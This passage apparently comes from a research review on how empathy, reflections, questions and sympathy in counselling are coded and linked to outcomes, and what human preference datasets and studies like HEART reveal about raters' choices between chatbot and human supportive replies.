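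However, the thresholds describe whole stretches of a session and shouldn't be applied to individual replies. When someone opens with "I can't do this any more", the helper has almost nothing to reflect, and a sensible reply probably includes a question.

### Matching the codes to the three empathy mechanisms

Studies of chatbots more often use EPITOME, the scheme in which Sharma and colleagues score a reply for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. They adapted it from older scales because those scales assumed long, live conversations, often with a voice to listen to. Its categories correspond roughly to the MI codes:

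| In EPITOME | Nearest in MITI | Nearest in MISC |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | None | Support |
| Interpretation | Simple or complex reflection | Simple or complex reflection, sometimes support |
| Exploration | Question | Open or closed question |
| Advice or information (scores 0) | Giving information, persuade, persuade with permission | Giving information, advise, direct |

The most serious mismatch between EPITOME and MISC is in how they code sentences like "This must be terrifying." In EPITOME, Sharma and colleagues count this as a strong interpretation, and so as evidence of understanding, while in MISC, Houck and colleagues count the very similar "That must have been difficult" as support, and so as sympathy. If preference training made a chatbot write "that must be so hard" in every reply, a study using EPITOME could report that the model had become more understanding, while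 one using MISC would report that it had become more sympathetic.

MISC seems more accurate about stock phrases, because almost anyone could write "that must be so hard" after skimming the message. But its distinction between stock phrases and reflections is a fine one. When a client doubts whether he can finish treatment, "Committing to this program seems terrifying" counts as a complex reflection because the counsellor names a feeling the client never mentioned. The two sentences differ in how closely they fit this client, which a coder has to judge case by case.

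The schemes also differ in how they treat questions. EPITOME ranks the specific "Are you feeling alone right now?" above "What happened?" MISC reverses that order, because it counts the second, an open question, as MI-consistent but not the first, which is closed (it asks for a yes or no). MITI gives both the same code. MISC's ranking also has some merit, since an open question leaves room for an answer the helper hasn't thought of.

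Personal stories, which can earn a strong interpretation in EPITOME, get no code in MITI and count as giving information in MISC.

The MI manuals are more useful on advice, because their codes depend on whether the person wanted it. But they only partly solve the problem of advice phrased as a question. In MISC, "Could you ask your friends not to drink at your house?" counts as a closed question, even though it recommends something. MITI coders can use the persuade code for a leading question, such as one asking a busy parent how a couple of days of daycare could hurt.

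### How well coders agree

Trained people apply most of these codes consistently. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist learned MITI from the manual and twenty worked transcripts. They then practised on three rounds of ten transcripts, discussing their disagreements, before coding 100 more independently. The study measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences between coders are small compared with differences between transcripts.

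| What they coded | Intraclass correlation | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.99 | 61% |
| Complex reflections | 0.94 | 56% |
| Empathy score | 0.90 | 71% |
| Simple reflections | 0.89 | 58% |
| Partnership score | 0.86 | 68% |
| Persuading | 0.74 | 84% |
| Giving information | 0.55 | 86% |
| Seeking collaboration | 0.42 | 77% |

The empathy result matters most here because it suggests that two people can rate understanding separately from warmth and largely agree. In the last rows, the coders often matched exactly because most transcripts had few or no attempts to seek collaboration. The correlation was still low because the transcripts varied so little that a few disagreements had a large effect on it.

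The high figures are probably somewhat inflated. Fifteen of the 100 transcripts came from a language model that the researchers had told to lecture and confront the client. These extreme cases are easy to tell from ordinary MI, and they raise the correlation by widening the spread between transcripts.

Two coders who agree on totals may still disagree about particular sentences, since each can count ten reflections in a session without marking the same ten. *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity* found that, in MISC-coded sessions from five trials on alcohol and drug use, agreement was generally higher for session totals than for single utterances. Preference data consists of single replies, so the reliability figures that counselling studies usually report may overstate how well coders would agree on it.

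Training coders to this standard takes work. The coders in *Correspondence between practitioners’ self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings* belonged to a group at Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm whose members train for 120 hours, code together every week, and double-code 12 recordings twice a year as a check. Using an older version of MITI, they reached good or excellent agreement on all but two measures. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers needed no more than an hour of phone calls, plus 50 to 100 practice posts, but they coded single posts with a much simpler scheme.

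Coding hundreds of thousands of replies requires a program. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs from RoBERTa, a language model that is tiny by present standards, and tested it on TalkLife replies that the crowdworkers had coded. It chose the right level for 80% of the replies on emotional reactions, 87% on explorations and 88% on interpretations. Interpretations are rare on TalkLife, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right about 78% of the time, compared with 73% for explorations and only 52% for emotional reactions. The trained program improved on that baseline most for emotional reactions, which express sympathy, and least for interpretations, the category closest to understanding. Newer models may well do better, and MI codes are a different task, but anyone who audits a chatbot automatically should check for this imbalance.

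### What the counts leave out

In a study by Jha and colleagues, chatbots scored higher on MITI than a psychiatrist's live sessions, but the researchers note that sometimes the best thing a counsellor can say is "yeah". A well-timed "yeah" gets no code, while a complex reflection in the same place counts towards competence, even if it interrupts someone who was about to go on. The psychiatrist's typical reply was seven words long, and the chatbots' typical replies ranged from 27 to about 46. A long reply has more room for a complex reflection, and one per turn is enough for full credit.

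The once-per-turn rule also gives a chatbot that ends every reply with four questions the same count as one that ends with a single question. If the four-question chatbot opens each reply with a reflection, its ratio of reflections to questions will be 1:1, which passes as fair, although the user may feel interrogated.

The counts also don't show whether a reflection was right. "And now you go to bed dreading what she'll do next" is a complex reflection even if the person actually lies awake worrying about money. MITI coders can lower the counsellor's empathy score for this, and reflections that often misread the client are an example of a 2. But coders need to hear the client's reply to notice the misreading. In Jha and colleagues' test, the client's lines stayed the same as in the original transcript whatever the chatbot had just said, so no client could correct it.

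Coders also lose information when they work from text instead of recordings. Tone of voice can turn a question into a confrontation, and a rising tone at the end can turn a reflection into a closed question. Coders reading a chat have only punctuation to indicate tone.

Many users haven't come for counselling, and that is the hardest thing to allow for. Someone who asks how much sleep adults need is well served by a correct answer. Yet giving information earns no credit in MITI, and doing nothing but educating the client is an example of the lowest score for cultivating change talk. Moyers and colleagues themselves say that MITI is of limited value when the goal isn't a specific behaviour, or when the counsellor doesn't want to steer the client in any direction. Both are true of the person who can't sleep and doesn't know what's wrong. For such conversations, they suggest keeping the empathy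 and partnership scores and the counts of questions and reflections, and leaving out the scores that depend on change talk.

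## Which helper behaviours go with better outcomes

MITI and MISC record what a counsellor does, but not whether it helps. To test that, researchers usually rate or count something in a set of sessions, measure how the clients fare, and correlate the two. They report the correlation as r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship. The results depend heavily on what they rate or count. Clients tend to do better when their therapist comes across as understanding, but the number of reflections a therapist makes, which ought to be a visible sign of understanding, is almost unrelated to how clients fare.

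### Empathy across a whole therapy

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Empathy, which they describe as understanding what another person is experiencing or trying to express, correlated with outcome at r = 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). If half of all clients did well, an r of 0.28 would mean that about 64% did well with the more empathic half of therapists and about 36% with the less empathic half. An earlier round of the same project (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) found a correlation of 0.31 across 59 samples. The link held across schools of therapy and kinds of problem, though its size varied considerably between studies.

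The studies in the 2018 analysis measured how good the therapist's empathy was over a stretch of therapy, not how often the therapist said something empathic. Depending on the study, the ratings came from clients, therapists or observers who judged the sessions. According to a detailed account of the results on the website Mad in America, clients' ratings predicted outcome best.

This could be because clients are in the best position to know whether somebody has understood them. But a client who is recovering may also rate the therapist more generously, and the same good mood will make their answers on the recovery questionnaire more positive. Observers' ratings are largely free of this bias and also predicted outcome, so the client's mood can't be the whole explanation.

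Therapists' own ratings have a different weakness, because focusing on feelings seems to make helpers feel empathic more reliably than it makes clients feel understood. In a role-play experiment, *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists who focused on the client's emotions rated their own empathy higher than therapists who focused on solutions. Clients rated the two approaches almost equally on the same questionnaire, at 58.4 and 58.2.

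None of this establishes that empathy causes recovery. Elliott and colleagues suggest that empathy may depend as much on the client as on the therapist. A client who can explain clearly what is wrong is easier to understand, and may have been more likely to recover anyway.

### Counting reflections

If empathy helps, one would expect reflections to help as well, since they are the standard way for a therapist to communicate it. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, tested this in a separate meta-analysis of 43 samples and 2,710 clients. Most of the studies concerned MI for drug and alcohol problems. The researchers grouped the results by when and how each study had looked for a benefit:

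| What reflections might predict | Clients | r |
|---|---|---|
| What the client does in the next turn | 743 | −0.01 |
| How helpful the client finds that moment, on reviewing a recording | 144 | 0.04 |
| How productively the client talks over the whole session | 409 | 0.14 |
| Ratings of the session afterwards | 72 | 0.01 |
| How the client is doing after therapy | 1,734 | 0.03 |

None of these correlations differs reliably from zero. In the example above, an r of 0.03 would mean 51.5% of clients doing well instead of 48.5%. The 0.14 looks more promising, but it comes from studies that only compared session totals, so it could arise because clients who talk productively give the therapist more to reflect.

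Complex reflections did no better than simple ones. This casts some doubt on the MITI threshold, which requires half of all reflections to be complex. Elliott and colleagues sensibly suggest that the more a therapist adds to what the client said, the more chances there are to get it wrong. Reflections of change talk (0.12) and reflections that summarised several of the client's statements (0.15) did slightly better, but again not reliably.

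A near-zero correlation doesn't prove that reflections are useless, because good therapists adjust to their clients. Suppose every reflection removes one point of distress. A therapist gives five to a client who would otherwise have ended therapy with a distress score of 10, and fifteen to a client who would have ended at 20. Both clients finish at 5. Anyone correlating reflections with outcomes would find no relationship, even though the reflections did all the work. The studies of the next turn are less exposed to this problem, since they look at what the client does immediately after each reflection, but therapists also choose their moments. (The researchers also entered a zero whenever a study said only that a result was not significant, which pulls the average down. On the other hand, the pattern of results across small and large studies suggested that even 0.02, the overall average,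 might be too optimistic.)

When coders count reflections, a failed one also counts as much as a successful one. Elliott and colleagues give an example of each from the therapy of a client they call Paula. In the successful one, Paula worries about becoming too aggressive as she learns to stand up for herself, and the therapist sums this up as looking for a healthy balance. Paula agrees before the therapist has finished. In the failed one, the therapist makes an ambitious guess about how Paula criticises herself. Paula sighs, says nothing for almost nine seconds, and then says no.

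So outcome is substantially linked to empathy judged as a whole, but hardly at all to the number of reflections. A skilled therapist probably reflects at the right moment and notices when the client doesn't agree, and counting reflections doesn't measure either skill. Elliott and colleagues found no quantitative research on how *well* therapists reflect, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

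### The change-talk chain

In MI's theory, a counsellor's open questions, reflections and affirmations lead the client to voice change talk, which makes change more likely. *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion* explains the effect of change talk with self-perception theory, which holds that people act more readily on attitudes they hear themselves express than on what others advise. On this view, a client who says "I don't want my kids to see me like this" is more likely to drink less than one who hears the same reason from a counsellor.

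Magill and several co-authors have tested the chain twice, first in *The technical hypothesis of motivational interviewing* (2014) and then in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (2018), which drew on 36 primary studies and 3,025 participants. *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* summarises what a recent meta-analysis, evidently the 2018 one, found for each link:

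| Link | Result |
|---|---|
| More MI-consistent behaviour → more change talk | Yes, a large association |
| More MI-consistent behaviour → *less* sustain talk | No; sustain talk also rose, by a medium to large amount |
| More MI-inconsistent behaviour → more sustain talk | Yes |
| Higher share of MI-consistent behaviour → higher share of change talk | Yes, but small |
| More change talk → better outcome | No evidence |
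| More sustain talk → worse outcome | Yes, but small |
| Higher share of change talk → better outcome | Yes |
| Empathy and the general spirit of MI → the predicted benefits | No evidence |

The first two rows are consistent with each other, because a counsellor who keeps asking about drinking will hear more said both for and against it. Using shares instead of totals adjusts for the amount of talk, and a small association remains.

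The chain is therefore weaker than the theory proposes. Clients' arguments against changing appear to predict outcomes at least as well as their arguments for it. One study covered by the review *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* followed homeless adolescents after 54 recorded sessions. On average, they said they didn't want to change or couldn't less than once every five minutes, but those who said so were much less likely to be abstinent one and three months later. Stated reasons for changing were associated with less drug use at one month, but statements of commitment did not predict outcomes. Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley (2019), who pooled early results on the subject in *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, likewise concluded that some kinds of change talk are more meaningful than others.

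It is also harder to tell whether the second link is causal. A client who has already decided to go on drinking will probably say so and then go on drinking whatever the counsellor does, so the client's words can predict the outcome without causing it. The order of events helps somewhat in judging whether the first link is causal. In 97 brief sessions at an emergency department, described in the same review, change talk followed MI-consistent remarks significantly more often than chance would predict, which was true of no other counsellor behaviour.

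*Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* examined 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia, remark by remark. Reflections and questions about taking medication often drew change talk, while affirmations mostly drew neutral replies. The study also concluded that a combination of techniques, in a relationship the patient trusts, may matter more than any single technique.

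The chain has limited relevance to somebody who can't sleep and doesn't know why, because that person has no particular change to argue for or against. The result for MI-inconsistent behaviour, which includes advising without permission, carries over best. Clients who got more of it made more arguments against changing. This is some evidence against a chatbot giving unrequested tips, but the category also includes confronting clients and ordering them about, which could account for most of the effect.

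### Do reflections do better than questions?

There is less research on questions, and it is no more conclusive. *The use of questions in psychotherapy* (2023) reviewed studies of what happens immediately after a therapist asks a question. Questions, especially open ones, could lead clients to express more emotion and explore their feelings further. But questions were also sometimes associated with less smooth sessions and with clients seeing the therapist as less empathic and less helpful, so a question may help a client explore their feelings and still lower their opinion of the therapist.

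A 1988 analysis of eight brief therapies by the psychologist Clara Hill and colleagues found the same conflict. Hill later described the cases at length in *Therapist Techniques and Client Outcomes*. The more open questions and paraphrases a therapist used, the more the client's anxiety fell by the end of therapy. But when clients watched a video of each session right after it and rated how helpful each thing the therapist said had been, they rated open questions among the least helpful, along with closed questions and direct guidance. They rated the therapist's personal disclosures most helpful.

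The clients gave lower ratings to a behaviour that went with their improvement, as a critic of preference training would predict. But this is weak evidence, because with eight clients a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to pass the usual test of significance, and one unusual client can create or destroy it. Hill's team also compared many behaviours with several outcomes, so some correlations will look strong by chance. Goates-Jones's *Psychotherapy Process in the Exploration Stage* (2004), a later thesis that Hill supervised, did not confirm that the type of response a therapist gave helped predict how helpful it seemed.

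Closed questions are associated with somewhat worse outcomes than open ones. In Hill's cases, clients whose therapists used fewer closed questions and more paraphrases gained more in self-concept, and the benefits listed in the 2023 review apply particularly to open questions. This is consistent with MISC, which credits open questions but not closed ones. The evidence is still fairly weak grounds for judging any single reply, since a closed question like "Is it your new manager?" might be the most useful one to ask.

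The evidence does not favour reflections over questions. Both can draw out change talk, but neither is reliably linked to later outcomes. A task force of psychotherapy organisations commissioned the 2023 review of reflections as part of a survey of 27 skills and methods. The task force judged the evidence on clients' immediate responses to be mixed for questions, reflections and advice. For outcomes at the end of treatment, it judged the evidence on reflections to be mixed and found too little research to judge questions. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a systematic review, found only eight studies that related therapists' statements to symptoms, and their correlations went in both directions.

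MI's preference for two reflections per question may still be good advice, but these studies don't show whether a chatbot that replaced its questions with reflections would leave its users better off.

### Sympathy, affirmation and support

Of the eight simple skills the task force considered, it called only "affirmation/validation" demonstrably effective by the end of treatment. This suggests that warmth matters, although the category is broader than MITI's affirmation code and probably reflects a therapist's general regard for the client more than the number of kind remarks.

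In Hill's eight cases, by contrast, clients gained more in self-concept when therapists gave less approval, a category that includes reassurance. The caution about eight clients applies here too, and therapists may have reassured some clients because they were doing badly.

MI research can't settle the matter, because "MI-consistent behaviour" combines support with reflections and open questions. Studies that measure empathy in text may have a similar problem. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy* used a language model to score therapists' remarks in 1,573 sessions for interpretation, reflection, emotional reaction and exploration. The first three tended to occur together, so the researchers averaged them into one scale of general empathy. Exploration stood apart as a dimension of its own. Therapists who expressed feeling in a remark often conveyed understanding in it as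 well, so it is difficult to find out from ordinary sessions what sympathy does alone. (A language model might also blur the first three categories more than a trained coder would.)

*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) separated two things therapists usually combine: comforting people and helping them see things differently. In the experiment, 89 people watched a distressing film of nine and a half minutes about child prostitution, cruelty to livestock and Nazi concentration camps. Each then talked about it for five to ten minutes with someone close to them, usually a friend, whom the researchers had secretly briefed. The researchers had told half of these listeners to comfort the viewer by listening, expressing understanding and showing sympathy, and the other half to stay emotionally neutral. They had also told half of each group to suggest a more hopeful view of the film,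 for example by pointing out that the footage had helped to close the livestock markets. Two days later, the viewers watched the film again.

| Measure | With comforting / without | With reframing / without |
|---|---|---|
| How upset, straight after the talk (1–10) | 7.01 / 6.23 | 6.17 / 7.10 |
| How upset, after seeing the film again (1–10) | No significant difference | 5.70 / 7.08 |
| Closeness to the listener, straight after (1–7) | 6.46 / 5.95 | No significant difference |
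| Loneliness, straight after (20–100) | 30.6 / 35.1 | No significant difference |
| Benefit of the talk, rated two days later (1–7) | 4.51 / 3.96 | No significant difference |

Comforting made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but both effects were gone two days later. It didn't make the film less upsetting, and right after the conversation the comforted viewers were more upset than the others. Even so, they tended to say the conversation had helped them more. That difference fell short of statistical significance, so it is only a hint. If it is real, people credited comfort with a recovery that came from reframing.

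Nils and Rimé point to a similar result in an earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues (2004), who had people talk about an upsetting film to a supportive listener, to a challenging one or to nobody. Only those who talked to the challenging listener recovered better than people who hadn't talked.

The reframing listeners offered facts and a point of view, which a MITI coder would label as giving information or persuading rather than asking questions. Listeners in all four groups were given the same few questions to ask, such as which part of the film was most shocking, so the experiment can't show whether questions help or whether chatbots should ask more of them. Read literally, it is better evidence for making well-informed comments than for showing curiosity.

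But the comments were well informed because the researchers who wrote them knew exactly what everyone had just seen. A friend of the person who has barely slept since changing teams doesn't have that knowledge, and may have to ask what the problem is before trying to reframe it.

Comfort and reframing also didn't interfere with each other, so a helper can offer both. Nils and Rimé suggest that comfort fits best soon after the event, when people mostly want support and resist seeing things differently, and that reframing fits better later. A chatbot that began with sympathy would be following this advice if it later moved on to reframing.

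### Feeling understood and being understood

Most of the studies in the 2018 meta-analysis measured whether the therapist *seemed* to understand. A smaller group measured empathic accuracy, for instance by having therapists predict how clients would describe themselves and comparing the predictions with what the clients said. Accuracy predicted outcome less well than the impression of empathy did. Mad in America quotes the paper as concluding that there is "no evidence" that predicting clients' views accurately is effective. This result challenges the view that chatbots should put real understanding ahead of the appearance of it.

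It may partly be a fault in the measurements. Predicting somebody's answers to a questionnaire is a narrow skill, and a therapist could be poor at it but know exactly why the client dreads Mondays. A later study, *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues, 2019), measured accuracy session by session and did find a link with symptoms. After each session, 93 clients rated their emotions and their 62 therapists estimated those ratings. The therapists tended to overestimate negative emotions and underestimate positive ones. When they misjudged a client's positive emotions, the client reported more symptoms at the next session. The study is correlational and concerns feelings, not circumstances, but it links being understood, as distinct from feeling understood, with better outcomes.

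It also suggests how sympathy can go wrong. Helpers who expect distress will tend to overestimate it. For example, "I'm so sorry you're going through this" assumes that the person is mainly suffering, but somebody who has just left a bad marriage may be mainly relieved.

Asking is the obvious way to avoid such mistakes, but people underrate it. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining yourself in another person's place helps you judge what they think or feel. About two thirds of people in a preliminary survey expected it to help. Across the experiments it didn't, and if anything it made people slightly less accurate.

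The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. One member of each of 104 couples guessed how much their partner agreed with 20 opinion statements. Some guessers could use any method they liked. Before guessing, others spent five minutes either writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it or asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

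| What the guesser did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.90 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 7.05 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 7.55 |

Unsurprisingly, people guessed an opinion better after hearing it, but confidence ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups. On average, the guessers thought they had about 14 answers exactly right, when they had about 6. These couples had been together for ten years on average, and still could not tell when they needed to ask. A helper has even less reason to feel certain of having understood a stranger's message.

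Those who asked about only half of the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had deliberately chosen unrelated statements, whereas the facts of someone's life are much more closely connected, so a good question about a new manager might also reveal a lot about the lost sleep. Still, the result suggests that asking some questions isn't enough to ensure understanding. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the partners benefited from being understood.

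Feeling understood may help people even when the understanding is imperfect. It could keep them talking, make them willing to mention something embarrassing, or bring them back for another session. If empathy works this way, a rater who prefers the reply that *seems* more understanding is rewarding something useful, and sounding caring is less distinct from helping than it first seems.

The impression of empathy can affect some outcomes much more than others. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* compared patients who rated their family doctor's empathy in the top third with those in the bottom third. After face-to-face appointments, the top group had 36 times the odds of being satisfied, but only 6 times the odds of feeling better able to cope (enablement). For telephone appointments, the figures were 20 and 6. Odds ratios for different outcomes aren't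 exactly comparable, and the same patients supplied all the ratings, so some of this is bound to be general goodwill. Still, a system trained to maximise satisfaction would learn much more about seeming empathic than about helping people cope.

A client's report of feeling understood is also based on much more evidence than a rater's impression of a reply. The clients in the 2018 meta-analysis had 25 sessions on average, so they had time to see whether the therapist remembered what they said, accepted corrections and made sense of their lives. A paid annotator sees one message from a stranger and a few sentences in answer to it.

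## What raters choose

In public datasets of raters' choices, raters tend to prefer advice to questions but have no consistent preference between advice and sympathy. On the whole, the datasets don't show a simple preference for sympathy over questions. Raters' preferences seem to be different in experiments on emotional support, where they have to pick the more empathic reply instead of the better answer.

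### Finding out what a dataset rewards

Researchers usually study preference data by picking a suspect, such as length or flattery, and checking whether replies with more of it win. They can't discover a preference this way unless somebody has already thought of it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, reversed the order. They first looked for the ways in which paired replies tend to differ, and then checked which of those differences predicted raters' choices. They did this for seven public datasets, leaving out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems. The method has four steps:

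1. An embedding model converts each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one reply's list from the other's gives a numerical summary of how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to reconstruct these summaries from only 32 numbers, about four of which are non-zero for a typical pair. With so few to work with, each number comes to stand for one recurring difference, or feature, such as the use of emojis. It is positive if reply A has more of the feature, negative if reply B does, and zero if the feature doesn't separate them.
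3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the description doesn't fit them.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to the raters' choices:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, and β measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. The variable ℓ is the difference in word count between the replies, and the term γℓ controls for it. The constant α accounts for any general preference for A, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

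The results are easiest to read as changes in win rate. A change of +7 points for a feature means that, when two replies are equally long, raters choose the one with more of that feature about 53.5% of the time and the other 46.5% of the time.

The features capture much of what raters respond to, but not all of it. On average, using them to predict raters' choices gave 67% of the improvement over chance that a purpose-built reward model gave. In one dataset, HH-RLHF, the figure was only 30%, so most of what its raters responded to remains undescribed. The results are also correlations, so raters may favor a feature because it tends to accompany something else they like. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can still learn such a feature from the data.

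### Questions in the datasets

Five of the datasets have features that bear on sympathy, questions or advice. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' judgements of how helpful or harmless a reply is. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people started their own conversations about things that mattered to them and picked the replies they liked best. The Reddit data pairs comments written by people and counts one as preferred if it has at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt and vote on two models' replies.

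| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Asks a generic closing question ("Anything else?") | +8 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Includes specifics, such as targeted clarifying questions or concrete suggestions | +6 |
| HH-RLHF | Asks the user "why" | +4 |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids a generic "tell me more" | +4 |
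| HH-RLHF | Expresses affirmation or good wishes | 0 |
| PRISM | Offers generic emotional support instead of actionable advice | +7 |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | −5 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises actionable steps over advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 |
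| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Asks no follow-up questions | −9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers immediately without asking clarifying questions | −3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Asks clarifying questions or gives caveats before answering | −4 |

Effects of three or four points may well be due to chance. Nearly every feature was statistically reliable in Community Alignment, compared with between a third and two thirds of features in the other datasets.

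The earlier calculation of how training could make questions rarer used the 7-point margin for advice over clarifying questions in HH-RLHF. That margin comes from a scale with advice at one end and a question at the other, so a rater who chose the advice may have had nothing against the question. The other HH-RLHF features suggest that raters distinguish between kinds of questions. A targeted question seems to help a reply, or at least not to hurt it when the reply also gives concrete suggestions, while a vague "tell me more" seems to hurt it.

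Raters favored "Anything else?" over every other question, including "why", even though it doesn't ask about the person's situation. A chatbot trained on these choices could learn less about users even as it asks them more questions than before.

In HH-RLHF, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected lost 14 points. Movva and colleagues worry that a model trained on such data could learn never to sound unsure, even when it lacks the information to answer.

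The Reddit results look contradictory. Concise advice that doesn't ask for clarification gained 31 points, but replies without follow-up questions lost 9. The first feature combines several qualities, so readers may have been rewarding brevity or relevance. Or readers may dislike questions that replace an answer but welcome questions that accompany one. This second explanation would also fit the HH-RLHF results, but it fits PRISM less well, because follow-up questions lost 5 points there.

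A short question may do worse in training than these figures suggest, because the regression controls for reply length and a reward model doesn't unless the developer corrects for it. The autoencoder processes only the replies, without the messages they answer, so its averages combine messages that badly needed a question with messages that didn't.

### Sympathy in the datasets

PRISM comes closest to the pattern critics of preference training would expect. Its raters favoured generic emotional support over actionable advice by 7 points and marked down follow-up questions by 5 points. These are separate features, though, so the raters weren't necessarily choosing between a sympathetic reply and an inquiring one. PRISM also encouraged people to bring up contentious subjects, such as abortion and religion. A person who has just explained their views on abortion may not want actionable advice,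 and may take a follow-up question as a challenge.

In Community Alignment, sympathy has little or no advantage. A focus on emotions and empathy was associated with a 5-point loss. When Movva and colleagues averaged over individual raters instead, they got a coefficient of −0.02, which means that making a reply one standard deviation more focused on emotions would reduce its chance of winning from 50% to 49.5%. Raters also differed less on this feature than on almost any other, so the average doesn't hide a split between raters who strongly like empathy and raters who strongly dislike it. Actionable steps gained 17 points over advice about mindset.

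But many people in Community Alignment were asking about things like bike routes, sketching and what to wear to a formal event, where dwelling on their feelings would have been odd. Results can mislead when a trait doesn't fit the request. In the same dataset, replies that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the pairs and found that the losing replies had brought up the environment where it wasn't relevant, for instance in answer to a beginner who wanted to build a website. The raters may have been similarly unmoved by empathy because few had asked for it.

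Reddit's 10-point preference for "anecdotes or encouragement" over concrete guidance is just as hard to attribute to sympathy, because a comment that begins "this happened to me too" offers company and often a good story, and most of the people voting on it aren't the person with the problem.

### What a dataset can't reveal

Suppose both replies to the person who can't sleep begin with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and then recommend different bedtimes. The rater's choice may show which bedtime sounds more sensible, but it can't show whether the rater values sympathy or questions, because both replies offer sympathy and neither asks a question. In the regression, z is zero for every such pair, so all values of β fit the data equally well. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its raters express.

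What a dataset can measure depends on how its makers produced the replies. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, but PRISM drew its replies from 21 different models, while a single model wrote the replies in Community Alignment, four at a time, on instructions to make them reflect diverse values. The PRISM replies differ in tone and style, and in 27% of pairs they differ over whether to ask a follow-up question. The Community Alignment replies differ in content, such as luxury or budget travel, and none of the 31 features that the method found there is about asking questions. Its raters may adore questions or detest them. (Some pairs may still differ in this way, since 32 numbers leave no room for rare differences.)

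If raters only compare replies that ask no questions, their choices give the chatbot no direct signal for or against asking. A chatbot that seldom asked questions before this training will probably still seldom ask them afterward, and its developer could check all the raters' choices without finding a bias against questions.

### People choosing between supportive replies

General datasets contain few people in distress, so experiments on emotional support are a better test. *HEART* (2026) took 280 unfinished conversations from a collection in which crowdworkers play a person with a problem and a peer supporter. It added 20 in which the person with the problem was rewritten to be angry or resistant. For each conversation, three people from a pool of 12 crowdworkers and clinicians wrote the supporter's next message, as did 16 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human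 judges then saw two messages, without knowing who had written them, and chose the one that better continued the conversation "in a natural and empathic way". According to the paper's main description, the judges had no scoring rubric, but the caption to one diagram describes them using it.

The judges preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons between a model and a person, preferred the person's in 35.8%, and called the rest a tie. The models won 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

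To compare the messages, the researchers had a language model label each one with the support strategies it used, from a list of 15 that included reflective statements, emotional validation, offering hope, suggesting options and clarification. People used the strategies more evenly than the models did. The gap between their most and least used strategies was 60 percentage points, compared with 71 for Meta's Llama models, 76 for Gemini and 80 for both GPT and Claude. The models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement, which made them sound consistently warm but often not very personal.

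The researchers suggest that this steady warmth helps to explain why raters preferred the models' responses. It may, but the counts describe what people and models wrote, not which strategies raters preferred. The models were also told to acknowledge feelings, while the human writers' guidelines stressed a natural tone and respect for boundaries, so part of the models' greater use of acknowledgement came from their instructions. Everyone was limited to three sentences, which rules out the long lists of tips that chatbots often send, so the results can't show whether raters would prefer sympathy to those lists. The "clarification" count can't be used as a count of questions either, because it includes restating what the person said.

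The human judges did not especially favor generic kindness. Some explained their choices by saying that a message named the feeling, asked for one concrete detail, offered a manageable next step or sounded natural. According to the researchers, people implicitly gave more weight to whether a message followed the specifics of the conversation and moved it forward, for example by asking a relevant follow-up question. In the 20 hostile conversations, the models did only as well as the average person. They mostly repeated the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere, while human writers were more willing to name the tension or set a boundary. This small sample suggests that raters notice when comfort has stopped working.

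(Some of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, whose model Polaris 4.0 came second in the study's ranking. That ranking doesn't affect the comparison of people with models as a whole very much.)

### Model judges and generic warmth

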